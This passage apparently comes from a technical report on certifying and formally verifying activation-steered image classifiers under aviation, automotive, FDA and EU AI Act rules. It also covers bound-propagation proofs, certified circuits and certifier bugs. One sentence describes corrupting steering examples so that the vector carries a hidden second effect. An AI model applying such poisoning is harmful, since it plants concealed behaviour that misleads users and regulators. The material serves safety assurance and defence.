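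A deterministic certificate for a steered network could fit this scheme in principle, if the proof covered the edit as part of the program and the requirement were precise enough to prove. Conditional guarantees would be harder to use because their assumptions must be justified. For ARGUS, the developer would have to justify the assumption that the learned boundary is in the right place (section 1), and DO-333 provides no easier way to do that.

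EASA has also written guidance specifically for machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper, dated 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). Its central idea, learning assurance, extends the objectives for software to the data, the training process and the trained model. The developer describes the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data represent them, and provides evidence that the model generalises and remains stable when its inputs change slightly.

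The concept paper is non-binding guidance for early projects. Rulemaking began later, and EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists responding to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act as the task's first objective. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal would seem to cover a steered image classifier, but a steered language model would have to wait for later rules.

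The joint committee's standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, has developed slowly. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given 31 December 2026. Even after publication, following the standard will count as an accepted way to meet the rules only once an authority has recognised it. Until then, manufacturers have to agree on their evidence with the authority project by project.

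A manufacturer that wanted to fly a steered classifier would probably have to describe the operating conditions, provide evidence that the calibration images represent them, and supply test results for the steered network as it will run on the aircraft. It would also have to include the classifier's errors in the aircraft's 10⁻⁹ calculation. Section 8 explains why testing alone can't support a number that small, and section 9 discusses how other components can help meet the target.

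### Road vehicles: malfunctions and shortcomings

In the EU, a national authority approves each type of vehicle, relying on tests and on documents that a designated technical service has checked. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can force a recall if a problem emerges later. ISO standards on vehicle safety are mostly voluntary in both systems, but manufacturers use them as evidence that they followed good engineering practice.

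Suppose a manufacturer steers a pedestrian detector to ignore reflections on wet roads. A memory error could flip the sign of α, making the detector more sensitive to reflections instead of less. Even if everything works as designed, the vector could also suppress the features that detect people in shiny raincoats.

The memory error falls under ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. At level D, random hardware failures that violate the safety goal should occur less than once in 10⁸ hours of operation. As in aviation, software has no such numerical target. The standard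 instead recommends development methods for each level. At levels C and D, formal verification is graded "recommended", which is weaker than "highly recommended".

The raincoat problem falls under ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that a system causes without any fault, because its design or performance falls short. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual piece of clothing, and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, including those nobody has thought of yet. They also set a criterion for acceptable risk and collect evidence that the system meets it, for example from simulations and test drives. Nearly all the steering failures in sections 2 to 4 would be of this kind, because the software ran as programmed and still produced a bad result.

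ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality of datasets, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. The steered detector's calibration images would reasonably count as a safety-relevant dataset, since they determine the vector. The manufacturer would need to explain why the images include enough wet roads and raincoats, and to test pedestrian detection in dry weather too, because the edit could harm it.

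UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, covers software updates to vehicles after approval. Manufacturers must have a system for managing updates. Before releasing one, they must assess whether it affects anything the authority approved, and if it does, they must go back to the authority. A new value of α sent to cars over the air would be a software update, even though it changes only one number.

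### Medicine in the United States: evidence about the device and its changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a diagnostic program may be sold as a medical device in the United States. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show in a submission called a 510(k) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For an image classifier, the evidence usually includes its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), measured on images not used to develop it. The FDA has no general numerical target comparable to 10⁻⁹.

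In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document that covers a device's whole life, including its risks, data and user interface. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the guidance covers both what a submission should contain and how makers should design, deploy and maintain the device. It was still a draft in early 2026, when the FDA listed the final version among its "B-List" topics, which it intends to publish as resources permit.

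The FDA has finalized a related guidance document on changes to devices after approval. It lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to a device and how the maker will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the December 2024 version extended the guidance from machine learning to AI in general and added a section on version control. The FDA published the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

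In a plan, the maker describes the modifications, gives a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The modifications must stay within the device's intended use. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties, so a maker may propose another approach but would have to persuade the agency that it is adequate.

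This scheme applies in the same way whether the maker changes a device by retraining or by steering. A reasonable submission for a steered classifier would describe the edit as part of the algorithm and report sensitivity and specificity with the edit switched on. If a ruler detector controls the edit, the submission would also report how often the detector fails and how those failures affect the diagnosis.

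### The EU AI Act: which products, and from when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national assessment bodies were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

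Annex I of the AI Act sorts these product laws into two groups. Section A includes the medical device law, so a diagnostic classifier that needs an independent assessment under that law counts as high-risk, and the AI Act's requirements apply to it directly. Section B includes the laws on civil aviation and the approval of road vehicles, and the Omnibus added machinery. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, and most of those amend other laws. The Act's main requirements bind manufacturers of these products, including aircraft, only through the rules the EU writes for each sector. This is why EASA's proposal responds to the Act.

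For factory robots, the Commission must amend the machinery law to include requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices and other Section A products, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements if the sector's own law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, so a supplier of medical software can't yet be certain which requirements will apply to its product in full.

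### Article 15 and the meaning of "appropriate"

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with backups and fail-safe plans, among other methods.

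A separate paragraph on deliberate attacks requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 sets no failure rate, lists no tests and does not mention proof. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine how hard the wording is to apply, given the findings of machine-learning research, and aim to narrow the gap between legal and technical terms. The gap is wide for steering, where "robust" has at least three technical meanings (section 1).

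The rule most likely requires a provider to consider all three, since a failure of any of them could make the diagnosis wrong. The examples used to compute a steering vector probably need the same protection as training data, even though the developer never retrains the network. Anderson and colleagues showed that corrupted examples can give a vector a second, unwanted effect while the intended one still looks normal. An authority is unlikely to treat such corruption as outside the rule's purpose just because the examples aren't called training data.

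There is only a weak argument that "as resilient as possible" will require proofs once they become practical for a given type of network. A proof is evidence about a system's resilience, and a provider might make a classifier just as resilient without one. But the phrase could still matter to steering. A supplier that knows a conditional edit avoids most of the harm to clean images, as in the experiments of Bareeva and colleagues, would have trouble defending an unconditional edit as the most resilient option available.

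### Who checks a medical classifier

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets these requirements. For a medical device, this check is part of the assessment that medical law already requires. For most diagnostic software, that assessment involves a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The revised Article 43(3) confirms that these bodies can also check the AI Act's requirements if they have the necessary competence (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law). They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on approved standards instead of an outside assessor, including AI in the product does not by itself remove that option.

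A steered classifier often contains parts from several sources, such as a network from one company and a sparse autoencoder from a university. The provider of the finished system must have a written agreement with its suppliers that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply. But this duty does not cover suppliers who release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that downloads an open-source autoencoder would therefore probably have to produce the evidence about it without the supplier's help. That could be a lot of work, because replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions changes the classifier even before any steering (section 1).

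### A supplier changes α

Suppose a hospital uses an approved skin-lesion classifier that steers its activations with a strength of −5 for every photograph, as in the two-number example in section 1. Doctors report that it misses some melanomas, so the supplier wants to change the strength to −4. The weights, vector and layer would stay the same.

The change prevents some missed cancers but causes some false alarms. The head outputs "malignant" when the score is above zero, and each unit of negative steering lowers the score by 1.4. A melanoma photographed without a ruler that would score 6.5 unsteered gets −0.5 at the old strength and 0.9 at the new one, so the classifier now catches it. But the second benign mole from section 1, which scores 6 unsteered because of the ruler in the picture, goes from −1 to 0.4, so the classifier now labels it malignant.

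Whatever the law requires, the supplier should treat a device with a changed steering strength as a new version, because otherwise nobody could tell later which strength produced which diagnosis. But a new version number doesn't settle whether the change needs approval, since even a minor change that requires no approval should get a new number.

In the United States, whether a supplier may change the steering strength α depends first on whether the FDA has authorised a change control plan that covers it. A suitable plan might allow strengths between −5 and −4 and freeze everything else. It might require the supplier to test each new value on held-out images, with minimums for sensitivity on photographs without rulers and for correct verdicts on benign moles photographed with rulers. The supplier could then release any value that passed under the plan. This is an interpretation, but it follows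 the guidance closely, because the change is specific and the supplier can test it.

Under the plan, the supplier would have to test the exact value of α it wants to release or obtain a bound that covers the whole range, because tests at the two ends wouldn't be enough. In the two-number example, the score is a straight line in α, so a photograph with the right verdict at −5 and −4 also has the right verdict at every strength in between. That isn't guaranteed in a deep network, for the reasons in section 4.

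Without a plan, the supplier has to decide whether the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If it could, an ordinary 510(k) device needs a new submission. This change almost certainly could, because it is meant to alter which cancers the device catches. A change from −5 to −4.999 that left every test verdict unchanged would be easier to defend as minor, and the supplier could document its reasons and proceed.

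### Is it a substantial modification in Europe?

Article 43 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current user will go on using the system. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

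The intended purpose stays the same, since the classifier still looks for skin cancer in the same patients, but the effect on compliance is harder to judge. The new strength changes the accuracy figures that the provider declared in the instructions. It also makes the classifier more sensitive to rulers, which makes it less robust. If the provider hadn't planned for the change, it is better interpreted as a substantial modification. The provider could object that accuracy is still "appropriate" at the new strength, so compliance is not "affected", but it would have to repeat much of the original assessment to show this. Recital 128 of the AI Act also supports a cautious reading, because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, although recitals only help to interpret the law and cannot override its articles.

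The closest published example is about hiring. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and is part of a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. It describes a human-resources department that uses the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights of a candidate-ranking tool and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. CERRE notes that the risks may shift even though no code or training data has changed, but leaves open whether the change would be substantial. Changing α raises the same difficulty, and its effects are harder to predict because it can shift the output in different directions for different patients, whereas lowering a cut-off can only add people to a shortlist.

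If the provider did plan for the change, the result is probably different. Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined and documented in advance, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. That might cover a classifier that adjusted its own α from new patients' data, but not one whose α an engineer resets by hand. The broader definition in Article 3 still helps the provider, because it requires the change to be unforeseen, and a change planned in the first assessment isn't. CERRE seems to read the law this way. In one of its examples, a provider recalibrates a hospital's risk model under a plan declared in advance, and the update probably isn't a substantial modification when judged by itself.

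In both jurisdictions, the answer depends mainly on what the supplier put in its file before the first approval. In Europe, CERRE observes, providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A supplier that includes steering strengths from −6 to −3 is freer to adjust the strength within that range later, but it has to show that the classifier is acceptable across the whole range.

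The supplier's obligations also depend on the date. Until 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to the classifier, and the supplier has to follow only the medical device rules, which have their own provisions on telling the notified body about significant changes. After that date, a classifier of a type already on the market remains exempt unless its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the European Union's Omnibus, the provider must then comply with the Act in full. A supplier that reduced α in September 2028 could therefore bring an older device under all the high-risk requirements. It is unclear whether one number counts as part of the "design", and the law does not explain how a "significant change" differs from a "substantial modification". Providers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without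 such a change, and these providers may include suppliers to some public hospitals.

If the hospital resets α on its own and the change is substantial, the hospital can become the new provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Future of Life Institute's text of the amended Article 25 lists what the original supplier must then provide, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A supplier that offers α as a software setting should probably restrict it to the assessed range.

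Even a properly planned change to one system can affect others that use its output. In CERRE's hospital example, a risk model feeds its scores to one system that advises on anaesthesia and another that monitors patients after surgery. Recalibrating the model may push its scores outside the range for which these systems were validated, so they could perform worse although they haven't changed. A skin classifier whose scores set the order of a waiting list would raise the same concern, since in a deep network a new steering strength can shift some patients' scores more than others and so change which patients a doctor sees first. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification applies to one system at a time and doesn't fit such chains well. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which the Maltese regulator IDPC announced in May 2026, but in June the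 Commission was still preparing those on substantial modification.

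## Can a steered network be formally verified?

Formal verification aims to produce the deterministic certificates described in section 1. A verification tool takes the network's weights, the set of inputs and the specification. It then proves that the specification holds, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. DO-333 lets aircraft developers use such proofs in place of some tests (section 5).

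Steered networks are hard for these tools to verify for the same two reasons as unsteered ones. The networks are large, and it is difficult to write a specification that captures what an engineer means.

### A steered network is another network

Suppose the layer after the edit multiplies the activation h by a matrix W and adds a bias b, which is a fixed list of numbers set by training. With a steering vector added, the layer computes

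W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv).

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with the same matrix and a new bias. The ruler classifier in section 1 had the score h₁ + h₂ − 5, and adding −5 times (0.6, 0.8) to its activations changes the score to h₁ + h₂ − 12. An engineer could store −12 as the bias, delete the steering code and get the same diagnoses.

Directional ablation changes the matrix instead. Removing the extent of h along a unit vector v is the same as multiplying h by I − vvᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, so

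W(h − (v·h)v) + b = W(I − vvᵀ)h + b.

The ruler classifier's score becomes 0.16h₁ − 0.12h₂ − 5. For the melanoma at (4, 2), the score is −4.6, as in section 1. Resetting the activation's component along v to its average for clean photographs changes both the matrix and the bias.

More elaborate edits add parts to the network. A sparse autoencoder adds a layer with one ReLU for each feature in its dictionary, so the CLIP autoencoders in section 2 add 49,152 ReLUs at every position in the image. A conditional edit adds a switch. If a linear probe controls the switch, the tool can split the problem into two cases at the probe's boundary and apply the edit in only one of them. The proof then covers the probe too, so it does not need to assume that the probe is right.

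A certificate for the original network covers only the original weights, so it no longer applies when someone steers the network. But the layers before the edit are unchanged, so any bounds already proved on their activations still hold. Only the later layers need a new proof.

### When the old certificate survives

Sometimes even the later layers need no new proof. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the highest competing score, so that the verdict is right whenever m is positive. Suppose someone has proved that m is at least μ for every input in the set, and that the later layers change m by at most L per unit of distance the activation moves. Steering moves every activation by |α|·‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The steered margin is therefore at least μ − L·|α|·‖v‖, and the certificate survives if

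μ > L·|α|·‖v‖.

A network with two inputs shows how much depends on μ and L. Let x₁ lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is

m = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − ReLU(h₂).

Both ReLUs receive only positive inputs across the set, so they pass them on unchanged and the margin is m = 3x₂ − x₁. The margin is 0.5 at the centre, where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and falls to its lowest value, 0.1, at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.4. Because it stays positive, the network is correct on the whole set.

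Subtracting α = 0.2 from h₁ leaves a margin of 0.3 at the centre, which still passes, but the margin at the worst corner falls to −0.1. A developer who tested only the centre would miss this failure. The verdict is right on the whole set only if α is below 0.1.

The transfer rule gives exactly this limit if L describes changes in h₁ alone, because the margin changes by 1 per unit of h₁. If L must cover changes in every direction, it rises to √5, or about 2.24, and the rule permits only strengths below about 0.045. The rule also doesn't distinguish edits that raise the margin from edits that lower it. Adding 0.2 to h₁ would raise the lowest margin to 0.3, but the rule would still reject that edit.

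For a deeper network, the simplest way to get L is to multiply the operator norms of the later matrices. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two activations. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses this product for the whole network to bound how far a change in the input can move the margin. In the example, the product for the layers after the edit is about 2.29, close to the true 2.24. But the overestimate tends to grow with depth. Ten later layers that could each double a distance give an L of 1,024, even if no activation is stretched that much at every layer. A certified margin of 5 would then cover steering strengths only up to about 0.005 for a vector of length 1.

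If the original certificate came from such a product, checking the steered network takes less computation. Adding the same steering vector to two activations does not change the distance between them, so the old L for the whole network remains valid. The developer can run the steered network on the photograph, measure the new margin, and check that it exceeds L times the size of the permitted input change. In the example, the product for the whole network is about 3.24 and the corners of the set lie about 0.141 from its centre, so the margin can fall by at most 0.46. The unsteered margin of 0.5 therefore passes the check, but the steered margin of 0.3 fails.

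### Bound propagation

Most tools instead use bound propagation, which computes limits layer by layer. Its crudest form, interval arithmetic, gives each number in the network a lowest and a highest possible value. In the example, h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference h₁ − h₂ is then at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and ReLU(h₂) is at most 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out a negative margin.

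The true minimum was 0.1. Interval arithmetic missed it because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.9 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 1.1, and no input has both.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that tracks such connections. CROWN writes the margin as a formula in the last layer's activations, then replaces each layer's activations with their formula in terms of the previous layer until only the inputs remain. In the example, the margin h₁ − 2h₂ becomes (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to 3x₂ − x₁. Its minimum over the set is 0.1, the correct value.

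The substitution is exact only if each ReLU is always on or always off. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 from h₁. The first ReLU then receives numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, so it is off for some inputs and on for others. CROWN bounds its output between two straight lines. For an input y, the upper line is (y + 0.2)/2, which allows an output of 0.1 at y = 0, where the true output is 0. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. Each ReLU whose input range crosses zero loosens the bounds, and this looseness accumulates through the layers. Steering changes which ReLUs have such ranges, so it can make a network harder or easier to verify.

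Two refinements reduce the slack. α-CROWN searches for the lower-line slopes that give the best final bound. (This α is unrelated to steering strength.) β-CROWN splits a ReLU that crosses zero into two cases, one for the inputs that switch it on and one for those that switch it off, so that the ReLU is exact in each. It keeps splitting undecided cases, and the specification holds if it can be proved in every case. The tool α,β-CROWN combines both refinements.

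Enough splitting makes the answer exact, but 50 undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, roughly a million billion. Zhang and colleagues explain that finding the smallest input change that fools a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. An exact tool called Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN computed an inexact bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

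Bound propagation also suits a supplier, like the one in section 5, who wants to adjust the steering strength later. The supplier can treat α as one more input with its own range, so that one proof covers every strength in that range. In the example, subtracting α from h₁ gives a margin of 3x₂ − x₁ − α, which is at least 0.01 for every α between 0 and 0.09.

### Certified circuits

The closest published work to a certificate for steering concerns circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to prove statements about networks with edited activations. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's components that reproduces the whole network's output. The components are single neurons in one of their networks and filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across the image, in the other three.

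Researchers usually test a circuit by patching, which means overwriting all activations outside the circuit while it runs. They replace these activations with zeros or average values. A circuit can pass with those values and fail with slightly different ones, so Hadad and colleagues wanted a proof that covers a continuous range of values.

One way to verify that a circuit is faithful is to join two copies of the network into one larger network. The first copy receives any image z whose pixels all lie within ε of those in a given image x. The second copy receives x itself but runs only the circuit, and every other component takes its value from the first copy. A verification tool must then prove that the circuit's score for the correct class stays within a tolerance δ of the original network's score on x, whichever z the first copy received. If it succeeds, the circuit is faithful for all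 the replacement values that nearby images can produce.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and checks the components one by one, from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the tool proves that the remaining components still stay within the tolerance. The researchers ran the search on about 100 groups of three images for each of four small networks. This table gives the average size of the certified circuits, the time to find one, and the share the tool could prove faithful.

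| Data set | Components in network | Kept in certified circuit | Faithful: zeros | Faithful: averages | Faithful: certified search | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.4 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 176 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 17.0 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 34.3 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 2,907 s |
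| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 65.6 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 5,409 s |

(The paper also gives the number of MNIST neurons as 31, but the layer sizes it lists add up to 34.)

Searches with zeros or averages took less than a second. The certified search reached 100% by design, because it never removes a component without a proof, so only the figures for ordinary patching are informative. These depend heavily on ε. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, 93% of the circuits found with averages were faithful at an ε of 0.005, but only 1.2% were at 0.05. The table uses 0.01. The figures also exclude circuits from ordinary patching that the tool could not verify or refute in time, which were 2% of the total on TaxiNet and 31% on CIFAR-10. The certified circuits on CIFAR-10 kept about nine tenths of the network.

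Hadad and colleagues ran a similar test in which the image varied and the patched components stayed at zero. Circuits found by an ordinary search stayed within the tolerance over the whole range of images in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, again compared with 100% for circuits found by the certified search.

These proofs do not carry over directly to a steering vector, because they cover only replacement values that some nearby image produces. A steered activation may be one that no input produces, as Mishra and colleagues proved for prompts (section 4). The paired construction could still express the specification from section 1. One copy would be the original skin classifier and the other the steered one, and both would receive the same clean photograph. A proof that their scores differ by at most δ over a declared set of clean photographs would certify specificity. For the other half of the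 specification, both copies would be steered, and one would receive the photograph with a ruler and the other the same photograph without it.

Such a proof would compare two networks, and both could be wrong. If the original classifier misses a melanoma, a steered classifier with nearly the same score will probably miss it too. The two networks could also classify an image differently if the tolerance is too large. In the tests with varying images, Hadad and colleagues allowed the score on GTSRB to differ by 5, which may be enough to change the predicted traffic sign.

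### How to specify a ruler

Proving that rulers make no difference requires a mathematical definition of a photograph with a ruler. Verification research usually uses the set of all images whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most a small ε. This set is easy to define, but it allows only faint changes, too small to add a ruler. An ε large enough to allow a ruler would also allow an enormous number of images that no camera could take, and the tool would have to prove the specification for those too.

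In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) define concepts in words. Their specification language can express, for example, the requirement that whenever a classifier outputs "truck", the image must show "wheels" more strongly than "ears". To score an image for "wheels", they average CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention wheels, then take the cosine similarity between that average and CLIP's vector for the image.

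Verifying CLIP's image encoder along with the classifier would be too much work. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by fitting a map, Mz + d, which turns the classifier's activation z into an estimate of CLIP's vector for the same image. The verifier then only has to check the layers after z, over a set of activations. The method needs no hand-labelled examples of each concept, and an engineer can read the specifications without knowing machine learning.

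A proof of this kind relates the classifier's output to a concept score that itself comes from learned components, so the guarantee is conditional. The fit for M and d minimises the average squared error over training images, which does not limit the error for a particular image. CLIP may also give a high "ruler" score to a strip of surgical tape. In addition, the proof covers a set of activations rather than a set of images. Unless someone also verifies the layers before z, that set may include activations that no photograph produces or omit some that photographs do produce.

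Ablating v removes every activation's component along v, so one can prove for all inputs that a ruler score measured along v is zero after the edit. The same proof works if v is a random direction. It does not show whether rulers still affect the diagnosis, because information about them can reach the output along other directions, so the specification has to be about the diagnosis.

In their position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) object that CLIP's scores are ambiguous because language is, and that they are imprecise for similar terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". They add that Mangal and colleagues' method reads a single layer, while simple visual concepts may appear in earlier layers and fade in later ones. They propose training a linear probe for each concept at whichever layer suits it, and then stating rules such as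 "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign".

Dankworth and Schwalbe want to search for violations rather than prove that none exist. A search could find an altered image that the network still labels a stop sign although the octagon probe no longer fires. This inconsistency would not show whether the probe or the label is wrong. A proof that no violation exists would not show that the label is correct either, since the probe and the classifier can agree and both be wrong about the sign.

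### Proofs about fog and darkness

One can also define the set with a simulator. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) did this for vehicle steering in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained small networks to keep a simulated car in its lane using one camera. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban main road, they trained one network only on clear weather and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

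At each of many points along the road, the simulator rendered the same view in clear weather and in, say, fog. Ghalan and colleagues then declared the set of all blends

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1.

Only the number s varies, and every pixel changes with it. Its range was divided into 16 pieces, CROWN was used to bound the network's output on each piece, and the worst result was kept. The specification limits the change in the network's command compared with clear weather, averaged over all the points on the route. The limit comes from a simple model of the car's motion and an allowance of 2.19 feet on each side of the lane.

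The researchers then compared the proofs with simulated drives for twelve combinations of network, road and condition, leaving out clear weather, where there is nothing to prove. The tool certified five combinations, and the car kept to its lane in all five. It rejected the other seven, and the car left its lane in five of those. In the remaining two, the car stayed in its lane, but the researchers found patterns of fog or darkness, varying from point to point, that would break the specification. The rejections were therefore correct for the declared set, which includes more than a single drive can cover.

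The proofs also revealed failures between the tested conditions. On the main road, full fog changed the command of the network trained on clear weather by only 0.69 times the limit, but a blend with s = 0.41 changed it by 1.01 times the limit. For low sun, the figures were 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. Steering could likewise fail at intermediate strengths even if it passes tests at both ends of the range (section 5).

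Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate values explain why the car left its lane in both conditions, but this seems incomplete because the drives took place at full strength, where the specification was satisfied. Averaging may be the cause. The average on the main road covers 133 points about 1.6 seconds apart, while an error at the limit would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. A large error at a single bend could therefore do the same and barely change the average. The researchers tried judging networks by their worst single point, but that rejected networks that drove well. They also fitted the 1.85 seconds to drives on the highway, so the agreement there is weaker evidence than it looks. The bound on the average is proven, but only experiments support the inference that a network within that bound will keep the car in its lane.

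The abstract's comparison with testing also needs care. Testing ten strengths at each of 133 points takes 1,330 runs of the network. Those runs would find the worst of the 10¹³³ possible combinations, which are too many to drive individually, because an average is worst when each point is at its own worst. The proof also covers the strengths between the ten.

The set's realism depends on its images, and a pixel-by-pixel blend of clear and foggy views only approximates light fog. The researchers first tried a physical formula for fog, but dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the simulator's. They excluded rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that two fixed images can't capture. For the skin classifier, the equivalent would be pairs of photographs with and without a ruler, but blending them would produce a transparent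 ruler. The set from section 1, with a solid ruler at any position and angle, would be more useful but harder to verify.

### Errors in the certifier

A software proof of robustness can be wrong if the software is flawed. Tobler and colleagues found that a published certifier by Leino and colleagues, which uses the product of operator norms, could certify fragile networks as robust. They took an ordinary network for handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network behaved as before, but the certifier now computed an L that was far too small. It certified the network as both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of those certified images, all within the size the certifier had ruled safe.

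A second bug made the certifier accept any output in which all the scores were equal, although the smallest change could break the tie either way. A third problem was that rounding could make L zero when the weights were very small. Even with correct code, the method would not give a proof, because it estimated each operator norm with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, and a proof needs an upper bound.

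Steering could expose bugs like these, because folding an edit into the weights produces networks unlike those the tool's developers tried. For example, ablation creates a matrix that maps one direction to exactly zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Their version approximates each operator norm from above and uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On a digit network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier. The proof assumes several standard mathematical facts, and rounding in the network itself is still an issue.

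The new certifier also handles only networks without biases. The mathematics would allow biases, since they cancel in a comparison of two inputs, but the verified code does not include them. Adding a steering vector amounts to adding a bias, so the certifier can't yet cover the most common form of steering. It could cover ablation, which changes only a matrix.

### How large a network can be verified today

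The size of network that a tool can verify depends on how much the input may vary. Ghalan and colleagues verified networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs in minutes on one graphics processor, because only one number varied at each point on the road. Hadad and colleagues let every pixel vary separately and needed an hour and a half per circuit for a network with 72 filters. Ghalan and colleagues also found that, for the same number of neurons, making a network deeper instead of wider loosened the bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7.

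Tobler and colleagues calculate L once, after which checking an image takes about 8 milliseconds. For their CIFAR-10 network, calculating L took hours. The approach is useful only for networks trained to keep L small, and this training can reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified 57.7% of test images correctly, and was both correct and certified on 35.95% for changes of length at most 0.141.

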